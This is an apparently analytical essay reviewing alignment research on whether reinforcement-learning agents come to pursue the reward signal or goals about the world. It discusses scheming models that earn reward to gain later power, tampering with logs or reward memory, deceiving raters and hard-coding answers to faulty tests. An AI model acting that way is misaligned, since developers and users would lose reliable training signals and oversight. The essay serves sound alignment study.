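His reply about genes repeats his argument against Turner's use of the same example, that evolution is slow and cannot train on imagined cases. On Hear This Idea, he added that if humanity lasts for many more generations, more people will probably aim explicitly at passing on their genes. He expects future training algorithms to discard lower-reward policies much faster than evolution discards unfit habits.

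But the brain also learns quickly from reward within a single lifetime, and people can imagine situations they have never been in. Yet most people who know that a drug or an electrode could stimulate their reward circuits don't arrange their lives around getting one. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner suggests that people come to care about things such as dogs, and because of these values don't want to become someone who cares only about stimulation. Cohen's points about evolution don't answer this argument about learning within a lifetime.

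The human evidence is mixed. Turner grants that some people value reward strongly and many value it weakly. He guesses that most people would rather feel the pleasure of pizza without eating any than eat pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. If people simply wanted to have eaten pizza, they would choose the pizza. But both Turner and Byrnes doubt that pleasure is the same thing as the brain's reward signal.

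People also have many innate drives that compete. A reader of *Reward button alignment* pointed out that addicts often want to stop wanting their drug, and that an AI might likewise turn against its button. Byrnes answered that addicts have this wish because they still have other drives, and that the designers in his scenario would switch off the AI's other drives first. An AI trained on a single number might have few drives that compete with its desire for that number, so the human case is weaker evidence about such an AI than about one whose rewards have many sources.

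### Whether settling early makes an agent less capable

Another of Cohen's objections applies directly to Finders Keepers. He told Hear This Idea that an agent becomes less capable if it grows convinced of one goal when its experience fits several equally well. In his example, an agent plays a series of video games, with fifty attempts at each. Suppose that in one game, "reach the star" and "go right" are equally likely to be what earns points. An agent that commits to one of them will succeed in all fifty attempts or in none, averaging 25, while an agent that tries one and switches if it doesn't score will average 49.5.

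This is a good reason to expect capable agents to stay open-minded about their tasks, but a weaker reason to expect them to stay open-minded about the reward channel. A robot convinced that reward comes from cans collects every can its designers want collected. It earns less than a more open-minded robot only if it has a chance to tamper, so if that chance never comes up in training, its conviction doesn't reduce the reward it earns there. Cohen's objection therefore counts against Byrnes's account only if an agent that learns to question its goals in general also learns to question whether its reward depends on the world at all.

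## The case that varied training favours one general reward-related goal

Training on many different tasks is the most likely way for an agent to learn a general goal of getting high reward. A robot that only collects cans can do well by treating reward as being about cans. If it also folds laundry, answers email and repairs computer programs, no single object explains all its rewards. It could learn a separate goal for each task, or one goal that covers them all, such as getting a high reward.

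Description length gives a rough way to compare learning a separate goal for each task with learning to pursue the reward signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 40 bits to describe what earns reward in any one task and 45 bits to describe the reward signal. The two are nearly even for one task, but for a thousand unrelated tasks the list of targets takes 40,000 bits and the signal still takes 45. However, "whatever the instructions ask for" would also be a single short target, and it is about the world. Varied training clearly counts against a long list of separate goals, but it is harder to say whether it counts against a general goal about the world.

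### Playing the training game

Ajeya Cotra gave an influential version of the argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Cotra imagines a company that trains one model, Alex, on a wide range of computer work, with rewards based partly on human ratings. To do well at so many tasks, Alex has to learn a lot about the world, including how its raters think and how its training works. The raters make mistakes, so a misleading answer sometimes scores better than an honest one. A model that works out what will score well, and does it, therefore earns more reward than one that is always honest. Cotra calls the higher-scoring behavior "playing the training game".

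Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes two reasons a model could play this game. A reward-on-the-episode seeker values reward for its own sake, while a schemer earns reward now to gain power later for some other purpose. (An *episode* is the stretch of actions that training scores together.) Carlsmith's reward-seeker values some part of the reward process, which could be the raters' approval or the number in the update, so the category covers several of the signal hypotheses along the reward channel.

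Cotra's argument depends on raters making mistakes. If ratings always matched what the company wanted, an honest model would get as much reward as one that did whatever got high ratings, and varied training alone wouldn't favour either.

### A causal graph of motives

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris put these motives into one framework in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). They propose that training strengthens whatever patterns inside a network cause behavior that gets those patterns selected. They define a *motivation* as a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to some result. The term describes what the model does, without assuming a separate "desire" in the network.

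The main example is a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a *reward model*, a second network that grades answers. In the causal graph, arrows run from the agent's actions to the tests and the score, from those to reward, and from reward to the influence a motive will have on the agent after release. A last arrow runs from that influence to long-run results in the world. To judge whether training will preserve a motive, you find its target on the graph and ask whether pursuing that target would also increase the motive's influence. Three families do as well as possible:

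| Family | Example of a target | Why training preserves it |
|---|---|---|
| Kludges | Passing the tests and pleasing the reward model, in the right mixture | Together these targets produce the highest reward |
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, or influence after release | The target is selection itself or a close cause of it |
| Schemers | As many paperclips as possible in the long run | The agent needs influence to make paperclips, so for now it earns reward |

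Since all three families can earn the maximum reward, reward alone doesn't determine which one training produces, much as a flawless record didn't distinguish between the box and the camera. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "implicit priors" for everything else that affects the outcome. These include the behavior a model learned by imitating text, the simplicity of a motive, the speed of acting on it, and the number of different goals that would lead to the same behavior. Disuse might also turn a schemer into a reward-seeker. If a schemer never has reason to do anything in training except earn reward, it might lose the machinery that connects reward to its deeper goal.

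Mallen and Shlegeris expect developers to stop training well before behaviour becomes optimal, so training can still produce a motive with a high enough prior probability even if it earns slightly less reward than another. They compare this to Bayes' rule, where the hypothesis that the evidence favours most need not be the most probable one afterwards.

Selection can favour a motive aimed at one stage of the reward channel over a motive aimed at another. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file. While its best method is to pass the tests, the number in the log and the value in the update rise together, and training strengthens the motive. If the agent finds a way to edit the log without changing the value in the update, training doesn't reinforce the edit, and the motive weakens relative to others. An agent that wants a high value in the update itself doesn't have this weakness.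 But training only favours the second motive in this way if the agent gets a chance to edit the log during training.

Kludges are closest to the separate drives that Turner expects, but the framework gives a reason to doubt that they will stay very piecemeal. When the agent meets a new kind of task, it has no drive tailored to it. If it still knows what would score well, training strengthens whichever motive led it to use that knowledge, and a general motive is strengthened this way on every new task. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn general patterns of text rather than memorizing passages. But they also point out that a company might use only a handful of reward functions. If a thousand coding tasks are all scored by tests, the agent has many chances to learn "pass the tests", and one drive per scoring method would be enough.

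### Several simple targets near reward

Mallen's follow-up, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, argues that if reward-seeking is plausible, similar goals are plausible for the same reasons. Each is a single goal that works in every training task, and none requires the model to reason about why reward is useful, as a schemer must.

One relative wants a high *return on the action*, meaning the sum of rewards that follow a particular action, with later ones discounted:

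$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Basic policy gradient methods strengthen an action in proportion to its return, the (possibly discounted) sum of the rewards that follow it. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, so without discounting, every action in the episode has the same return. In such training, an agent that cares about the episode's reward behaves identically to one that chooses each action only for that action's own return.

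Another agent similar to the reward-seeker is the influence-seeker, which wants influence after release, whatever its reward. Developers could tell the two apart with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the agent a high reward for doing something harmful. The reward-seeker accepts, while the influence-seeker refuses because accepting would prompt the developers to retrain it. Once developers select on such tests as well as on reward, selection no longer favours strict reward-seekers most.

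Splitting the general motive into these related motives does little to support the world-state hypothesis, because they all concern the agent's own training rather than cans or working programs. But it does mean that training favouring a general motive is weaker evidence that the agent wants the reward signal.

### A race between two strategies

*Physics of RL* turns the argument about variety into a simplified mathematical model. In each attempt at a task, the agent either reasons about how to get reward or relies on a *local skill*, a set of habits suited to that task. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, $a$ the average reward of those attempts, and $b$ the average reward of the rest. The agent's overall average is

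$$R = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

All three quantities can change, and the model tracks each through its log odds, $\ell_p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and likewise for $a$ and $b$. Applying a plain policy gradient to $R$ gives rules of this form:

$$\frac{d\ell_p}{dt} = \alpha_p\, p(1-p)(a-b)$$

$$\frac{d\ell_a}{dt} = \alpha_a\, p\, a(1-a), \qquad \frac{d\ell_b}{dt} = \alpha_b\,(1-p)\, b(1-b)$$

The first rule resembles the *replicator equation* from evolutionary theory, in which a type becomes more common if it does better than average. Reward-seeking spreads as long as the *skill gap*, $a-b$, is positive. The other two rules make each strategy improve with practice, so a strategy the agent rarely uses improves slowly. The constants $\alpha_p$, $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ are *learnabilities*, which set how quickly each quantity responds to training.

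In a single environment, reward-seeking starts out rare, so it spreads slowly at first even if it earns more reward than the local skill. Meanwhile the agent practises the local skill on nearly every attempt, and if that skill catches up before reward-seeking has spread, reward-seeking loses its advantage. Reward-seeking can win if its initial advantage is large enough, or if it improves quickly enough to overtake a local skill that began level with it.

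Adding environments changes how fast each tendency or skill is learned. Suppose there are $N$ equally similar environments, and that practice in one has a fraction $c$ of its effect in each of the others. The learnability of each tendency or skill is then multiplied by $1+(N-1)c$, where $c$ is specific to that tendency or skill. The multiplier is $N$ for the tendency to think about reward, if it carries over fully, and 1 for a local skill that doesn't carry over at all.

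Take a case with invented numbers. Reward-seeking attempts earn 0.8 on average, and for simplicity this stays fixed while they are rare. The local skill starts at 0.2, and $\alpha_p$ equals $\alpha_b$. The tendency to seek reward transfers fully and the local skill not at all. How many environments does it take for reward-seeking to reach half of all attempts by the time the local skill catches up? Dividing the rule for $p$ by the rule for $b$ removes time from the problem, and for a small starting share $p_0$ the answer is close to

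$$N \approx \frac{1}{p_0}\left[\int_{0.2}^{0.8}\frac{0.8-b}{b^2(1-b)^2}\,db\right]^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{3.9\,p_0}$$

The integral adds up the advantage that reward-seeking has while the local skill is rising.

| Starting share of reward-seeking attempts | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 260 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 2,600 |

Making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start raises the critical number of environments tenfold. This relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and *Physics of RL* reports a nearly straight line for its own version. It concludes that enough variety can make up for a very small initial tendency to think about reward.

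The result depends heavily on the assumption that local skills hardly transfer between environments. If 1% of each improvement in local skill carries over to every other environment, the advantage from variety in the same case becomes $N/(1+0.01(N-1))$, which never exceeds 100. An agent that starts with one reward-seeking attempt in 100 then needs 35 environments, up from 26. For an agent that starts with one in 1,000, no number is enough. Transfer is surely higher than 1% in some cases, such as when a programmer moves from one language to another.

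*Physics of RL* also simulates up to 10,000 environments that differ at random in their starting skills and learnabilities, with more transfer between similar ones. Variety again favored reward-seeking, provided that it earned more reward on average than local skills and transferred at least as well. Nobody has shown that these conditions hold in real training. The post proposes measuring them in small language models, for instance by teaching a model to occasionally reason about reward and then training it on one environment or several.

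The starting share depends on what the model learned before reinforcement began. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* emphasizes that reward can only act on motives the model tries out. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores the same point in a similar toy model, where an early lead tends to grow. If early leads do grow, two models could go through the same varied training and end up with different general goals.

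### How a trait spreads without earning anything

Reasoning about the grader could also become more common without helping at all. Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist, bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations some had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that training changes the traits of language models according to a formula that George Price derived for natural selection in 1970:

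$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here $T$ is how common the trait is, $s$ is how strongly a given answer shows it, and $\omega$ is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if the update favored answers that have the trait. The second term accounts for changes in $s$ for the same answer, and it is zero for any trait that depends only on the answer itself.

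If 10% of a model's answers mention the grader and an update makes each of them 1.2 times as likely, the share rises to 12%. The covariance is the average of $\omega s$ minus the product of the two averages, or 0.12 − 1 × 0.10 = 0.02, which equals the increase in the share. The formula gives the same result whether the answers scored well because they mentioned the grader or because careful answers happen to both score well and mention the grader.

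Soubki and Tan's team first checked the formula in a small simulation where they could calculate everything exactly. A trait that had no effect on reward became more common if it tended to occur in good answers and less common if it tended to occur in bad ones. They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were no hints, it didn't. Each question had four options, so a hint that was right 25% of the time was no better than a guess. The model therefore learned to follow hints only when doing so earned more reward than guessing. The formula's estimate of the change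 was within 0.033 of direct measurements.

A third experiment followed 15 internal features of a larger model during training on arithmetic word problems. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that the formula works in real networks. But calculating $\omega$ requires the model's probabilities after the update, and Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can't forecast where training will lead.

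Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for forecasting how a model's traits change during training. Researchers can use it to measure and compare the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team tested it on several training setups and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This supports the main idea of the toy model, but it doesn't establish which of these strategies a model will learn. Direct measurements are mixed so far. Apollo and OpenAI found that reward-seeking increased during training of OpenAI's o3, while *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) didn't find this effect in the open model Olmo 3.

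### Shared skills and the cost of thinking about reward

In the toy model, practice at reward-seeking does not improve local skill, or vice versa, which its author admits is probably unrealistic. An agent that wants a high score for a computer program still has to write the program, and would presumably use the same coding ability whatever its motive. A footnote in *Physics of RL* suggests letting local skill improve the reward-seeking attempts too, which would make it easier for reward-seeking to win.

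I think the footnote's conclusion holds only if reward-seeking still adds something.

Suppose both kinds of attempt use the same coding ability, so reward-seeking adds only what an agent gains by exploiting faulty tests. If 5% of tasks have a faulty test and exploiting it raises the average reward on those tasks by 0.6, the overall gain is 0.03. Reasoning about the grader also makes answers longer, which some training setups penalize. If the penalty is 0.02 per attempt, the skill gap shrinks to 0.01. If only 3% of tasks have a faulty test, the gap is negative and training suppresses reward-seeking, however many environments there are.

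One reader of *Physics of RL* similarly argued that reward-seeking may not be worthwhile if it merely relies on task-specific skills. It could still help on unfamiliar tasks, where working out what the grader rewards may be the quickest way to find out what the task is. Variety helps reward-seeking most when the instructions are vague and the agent can guess how the grader will judge its work.

### A general goal about the world

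The equations also apply to general strategies other than reward-seeking. If $a$ is instead the average reward of attempts to do what the user intends, variety favors that strategy over local skills in the same way. One reader observed that arithmetic probably generalizes well too, and it isn't reward-seeking. A language model that has learned to follow instructions may also start out trying to help far more often than it thinks about its grader.

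Which of the two general strategies wins depends on flaws in the reward. Suppose some tests reward the wrong answer, so that reward-seeking earns 1.00 on average and doing what the user intends earns 0.95. The gap is 0.05, compared with 0.6 at the start of the earlier example, so reward-seeking at first spreads about a twelfth as fast. But practice can't close this gap, because a model that does what the user intends never gets the reward for wrong answers. In the toy model, reward-seeking wins if training goes on long enough. Real training may end while the helpful strategy is still ahead.

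A helpful model could also get the missing reward by learning a few narrow exceptions, such as writing in the expected answer when a test is wrong. Mallen and Shlegeris allow for this combination, in which the intended motive has most of the influence on behaviour and a small kludge handles the rest. Such a model would earn as much reward as a reward-seeker on familiar tasks, but it wouldn't exploit new kinds of flaw until further training added another exception.

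A model can think about its grader without pursuing the reward signal. *Physics of RL* doesn't specify what "reward" means to the agent, as the discussion explains. Reward could mean what the grader wants, what will update the weights, or the number in a particular memory cell. An agent that asks what a good grader would approve of might behave well where no grader exists, and it would have no reason to overwrite the memory cell.

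Flawed rewards can also change an agent's beliefs without changing its goal. If a helpful model loses points for refusing to hard-code the answer to a faulty test, training might teach it that developers want the answer hard-coded, which is a mistaken world-state hypothesis. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest distinguishing this model from a reward-seeker by convincing it that developers don't want this. A model with the mistaken belief should then stop, while a reward-seeker should continue for as long as hard-coding earns points.

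## Which kind of simplicity governs neural networks

Cohen measures simplicity by the length of a program. Byrnes suspects that credit goes to simple patterns in the input. In the argument from varied training, one general goal is simpler than a thousand separate ones. These measures can rank the same two reward hypotheses in opposite orders. Carlsmith finds most discussion too vague about what simplicity means and how training is supposed to select for it.

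A network's inductive bias is also distinct from the prior of the agent it becomes. Cohen's agent assigns probabilities to the possible sources of its reward. The network's bias affects whether training produces an agent that pursues cans, one that pursues the signal, or one that is unsure and runs tests.

### Random networks mostly compute simple functions

A network's parameters, or weights, determine which function it computes from inputs to outputs, and many parameter settings give the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, asked how often each function comes up when the parameters are random. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions,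 or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, and the network can express almost all of them.

They drew up to ten billion random settings. If every function were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead, some functions came up over and over. The frequencies fitted a curve that, extended to all the functions, spans 39 orders of magnitude, with the most common function appearing about once in 89 draws. The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a compression program could greatly shorten the list of their 128 outputs. The pattern agrees with a bound from information theory,

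$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ approximates the function's description length and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network. This has the same shape as the Solomonoff prior.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) varies the bias toward simple functions to test whether it explains why networks generalize. The researchers used a ten-layer network of a type whose preference for simple functions weakens as its random starting weights become more spread out. They trained it on 64 of the 128 input combinations until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training half. With small starting weights, the network predicted simple targets well. With starting weights eight times as spread out, it did much worse on them. Both versions did badly on very complex targets. A learner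 that picked at random among the functions that fit did no better than chance.

The version with large weights gave the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times the average probability, but that wasn't enough, because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the better version, each function's probability roughly halves with each bit, so the two effects cancel. If the probability fell only as $2^{-0.9K}$, where $K$ is complexity in bits, functions 100 bits more complex would together be about a thousand times as likely as the simpler ones.

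These results seem to support Cohen's arithmetic, but $K$ here is estimated by compressing a list of outputs, and a compression program mainly detects repetition. It finds no pattern in the digits of π, even though a short program can print them. Similarly, a robot that collects cans until it can reach its memory cell, and then carries out an elaborate plan, might be following a very short rule. Its list of actions could still look more complex than that of a robot that goes on collecting cans. The experiments don't show whether networks favor short rules that take a lot of computation to follow.

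These results also concern networks that start from random weights, but a language model begins reinforcement learning with weights that are far from random. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training algorithm adds.

### The dispute over counting arguments

The difference between counting functions and counting parameter settings is central to a dispute about which goals training will produce. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the kind of argument involved: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Carlsmith considered such an argument about schemers, which are models that earn reward now to gain power later. According to this argument, more of the possible high-scoring models are schemers than are not, because almost any long-term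 goal could motivate scheming, while other models need fairly specific goals to score well. He puts more trust in a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied with a parody in AI Optimists' blog essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that the same reasoning implies networks should memorize their training data and fail on everything else. Four-digit addition has 100 million possible problems, and almost every function that correctly answers a training set of 992 gets nearly all the others wrong. Yet networks trained on those 992 do learn to add. Networks can also represent functions that generalize badly. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new data.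 Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible schemers is no evidence that training will produce one, and they put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose simplicity arguments Carlsmith discusses, objected that the parody relies on counting the wrong things. Suppose a network has 100 bits of memory. A rule that fits the data uses 20 bits, and the other 80 can have any value. A lookup table uses 60, and the other 40 determine its answers to new questions.

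| | Different functions | Settings of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 1 | $2^{80}$ |
| Lookup table | $2^{40}$ | $2^{40}$ |

Counting functions favors memorization by a trillion to one, but counting parameter settings favors the rule by the same factor, so the parody fails against anyone who counts settings. However, the corrected argument is a simplicity argument in another form, and one reader of the essay asked what the counting still adds. Using the argument requires knowing how many settings of a real network produce each goal. Nobody knows this, including for the two reward hypotheses.

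Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a separate goal whose content training could fill in. They treat talk of goals as a summary of behavior, and hold that a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet is, for practical purposes, aimed at the right things. This is reasonable for a system that stays in familiar situations. But the two reward hypotheses differ only in what the agent does when the reward channel is interrupted, and a capable agent could cause such an interruption itself.

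### Networks can fix on the easiest feature

Training can also favor whichever features of the input are easiest to detect. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images with a handwritten digit above a photograph. Every 0 was paired with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. Four standard image networks learned the task perfectly. Shuffling the photographs among the images didn't change the networks' answers, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks had ignored the photographs, even though one of the four networks could reach 95.4% accuracy from photographs alone.

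The team also built artificial data in which they could define simplicity exactly. A feature was simpler if the boundary separating the two classes needed fewer straight pieces. When the data contained one simple feature and 249 complex ones, the network used only the simple one. In another test, the simple feature was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while every complex feature allowed 100%. Networks still relied on the simple feature alone and got about 95% of new examples right. They scored above 98% on their training examples, so they must have memorized many of the examples where the simple feature was uninformative.

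A Bayesian learner would have switched away from the simple hypothesis. That hypothesis loses one bit on each uninformative example, so after a thousand examples it would be about 100 bits behind. In Cohen's argument, one decisive test can overturn any finite prior. Training a network doesn't have to work that way, because the network can keep using the feature it already relies on and memorize the cases where that feature fails.

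For the can robot, this bias favors the lit lamp over the can. It does not favor the memory cell, which never appears in the robot's pictures. If designers hid the lamp, the same bias would favor the can.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used specially constructed data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. All of this work is on classification, and an agent that chooses its own actions may behave differently.

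### Counting effective parameters

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, measures the complexity of a solution by how precisely the parameters must be set to get it. Suppose a policy has two parameters, and its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy, is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The settings with regret below $\varepsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$. If the second parameter has no effect, so that the regret is only $w_1^2$, these settings form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's width only tenfold.

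The *local learning coefficient*, $\lambda$, is the power of $\varepsilon$ at which this region shrinks. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. When every parameter matters, as with the disc, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, so $2\lambda$ can be used as an effective parameter count. This count can be far below the number of weights in the network.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory from prediction to reinforcement learning. For an idealized Bayesian learner that has seen $n$ episodes, they proved that a policy's region of parameter space has a score of roughly

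$$F = nG + \lambda \log n$$

where $G$ is the policy's regret, and that lower scores mean higher probability. A simple policy with some regret can beat a complex one with less until $n$ reaches a critical value $n^*$, given by

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\text{difference in } \lambda}{\text{difference in } G}$$

If the reward channel is flawless, an agent that pursues cans and one that pursues the signal have the same regret. The critical value is then infinite, so the simpler policy remains favored however long training lasts. The odds in its favor grow in proportion to $n$ raised to the difference in $\lambda$. If that difference is 5, going from a thousand episodes to a million multiplies the odds by $10^{15}$.

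When exact hypotheses fit the data equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their odds fixed. The odds shift here because each policy is a region of parameter settings, most of them slightly wrong. More data eliminates those settings, and a policy that needs precise settings loses more of its region.

### The cheese in the corner

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated mouse in an empty room of 11 by 11 squares. The mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted for each step it takes, so with a discount factor of 0.98, cheese ten steps away is worth about 0.83. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it is on a random square. "Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" earn the same reward in the first kind of episode, so only the second kind distinguishes them. They trained a 15-layer network with REINFORCE, varying the discount factor and the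 share of episodes with randomly placed cheese (from 40% to 70%), with 14 or 15 runs for each combination.

In their main setting, where 60% of episodes placed the cheese at random (a caption in the paper implies about two-thirds), most runs went through three stages. The researchers estimated $\lambda$ in 25 of these runs.

| Stage | What the mouse does | Average estimate of $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
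| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

The regret hardly changed within each stage but dropped sharply between stages, where $\lambda$ rose just as sharply. By the team's fitted formula, the mouse took about 990 updates to reach the second stage at a 60% share, and about 70 more for every extra ten percentage points. At a discount factor of 0.99 and a share of 60% or 70%, it skipped the second (corner) stage.

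After 2,000 updates in the team's example run, the mouse still preferred the corner, even though most of its episodes had rewarded it for going elsewhere. Earlier work had found that if no episodes separate the goals, the mouse learns to prefer the corner and never corrects this.

According to the formula, rare evidence might act slowly. The second and third stages differ in $\lambda$ by about 203. If their regrets differ by 0.01, the critical value is about 250,000 episodes. If only one episode in 10,000 separates the policies, and the simpler policy earns one unit less reward in each such episode, the critical value is about 35 million. So if pursuing cans is the simpler policy, a few glitches in the reward channel might never shift a network to pursuing the signal. If pursuing the signal is simpler, glitches can only add to its advantage, because they reward pursuing the signal.

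The experiment supports the predicted order of stages, but not necessarily these numbers. The proof is about a Bayesian learner, and how closely gradient descent follows one is an open question. Both of the mouse's goals were about the world, and it couldn't reach its reward signal, so the study doesn't show whether a policy that pursues the signal has a higher or lower coefficient than one that pursues cheese.

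### Limits on depth and computation

The Solomonoff prior doesn't account for how long a program takes to run, but a network's fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can perform before producing an output. A *speed prior* penalizes hypotheses for running time as well as length.

Such a limit favors the more direct policy. A robot that values cans and a robot that values the signal will both pick up a can they see, but the second also has to work out that doing so will raise the signal. Carlsmith makes a similar point about schemers, whose additional reasoning about when to cooperate might take up more parameters. Belrose and Pope describe deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, which would struggle with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to require. They add that networks favor functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a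 schemer has to change its behavior abruptly in response to a subtle cue. An agent waiting for a chance to tamper would also have to make such an abrupt change.

These arguments are brief, and Belrose and Pope offer no experiment on goals to support them. Networks can learn to change their output abruptly when a task rewards it, as in chess, where moving one pawn can change the best move. Language models can also get around the limit on depth by writing out their reasoning and reading it back, which mostly requires extra text. A robot that has once worked out that cans raise the signal could store that conclusion as a habit and then act as fast as a robot that values cans.

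### What pretraining has already paid for

Pretraining, the text prediction that comes before reinforcement learning, gives a language model concepts such as "reward", "grader" and "what the user wants". Carlsmith gives a rough upper limit on how many parameters one concept takes up. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes up about a million parameters at most. A model with a simpler goal saves less than that, because it needs the concept anyway. The only extra parameters are those that make the concept guide behavior.

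Carlsmith thinks a model probably needs very few parameters to point to one of its concepts. If it had $2^{50}$ concepts, it could give each one a 50-bit label, so pointing to a typical concept might take about 50 parameters. He also doubts that a complex concept is harder to point to than a simple one. In his example, "pleasure" may be simpler than the Japanese aesthetic idea of *wabi-sabi*, but someone who understands both may find either equally easy to pursue.

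The policy gradient rule suggests that how readily a network comes to rely on a concept could depend on how active the corresponding feature is. A reward changes the weight on a feature in proportion to the feature's activity, and the feature's effect on the next decision is its weight times its activity. The change in its effect therefore grows with the square of its activity. Suppose "what the user wants" has an activity of 2 while the model works, and "what the grader will check" has an activity of 1. After a rewarded answer, the first feature's influence grows four times as much as the second's. This calculation does not depend on the length of the shortest program for either concept.

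A model that reads a request probably strongly represents what the user wants. If the prompt includes the tests and scoring rules, the model may represent the grader just as strongly. It has also read about the number used in the weight update, but few tasks activate that concept. Carlsmith's argument that a model can easily reuse existing concepts in its goals isn't based on measurements of goals. It has some support from a study by Hermann and Lampinen, cited by Shah and colleagues, in which training increased a network's reliance on useful features that were already partly readable before training.

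### Where the measures conflict

The table applies each measure to the can robot and to a language model that earns reward for code that passes tests.

| Measure | Can robot | Language model writing code |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter-function bias | Cans, if continuing to collect them is the more regular behavior | Little guidance, since its weights aren't random |
| Easiest feature | The lamp if it is visible, otherwise cans | Passing the tests, if the results are in view |
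| Local learning coefficient | Whichever policy needs less precise settings, which nobody has measured | The same |
| Depth and computation | Cans | The request itself, unless the model reasons in writing |
| Reuse of learned concepts | Cans, if the robot learned about them first | Whichever concept is most active during the task |

Program length and ease of extraction differ most clearly for the memory cell that stores the reward. "The number in the cell" could be a very short pointer in a rich world model, but a network that never observes the cell has no feature that represents it. Program length also conflicts with limits on computation, because "maximize the signal" is a short rule that takes many steps to apply.

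How much a small difference matters also depends on the measure. Suppose pointing to the user's wishes takes 50 more parameters than pointing to the signal. Carlsmith would call this trivial, because freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly improve the model's performance. But if each parameter stands for one bit and probability halves with every bit, the odds favor the signal by about $10^{15}$ to one. If the 50 parameters all need precise values, the learning coefficients differ by 25, and after a million episodes the odds are $10^{150}$ to one.

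Carlsmith's estimate assumes that simplicity matters only by freeing capacity, so it can't show that simplicity is unimportant. The larger figures treat the network as a learner that samples from all its possible parameter settings. But training changes a pretrained model in small steps from its existing parameters, and the model may never get near the simplest solution.

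## Evidence from game-playing and maze agents

Experiments can show which goals training favors in practice. Most such experiments in deep reinforcement learning look for goal misgeneralization in simple video games, by testing agents in situations where two goals that coincided in training require different actions.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the team placed the coin randomly, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles.

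Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it, and moving it more often helped further. Even the agent that had only seen coins at the end missed them somewhat less often than it would have if they had been invisible, so "go right" doesn't fully describe its goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also reports that more varied training prevents the error in CoinRun. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent using a different algorithm came to go for the coin by continuing to learn in the test levels, although it received no reward there.

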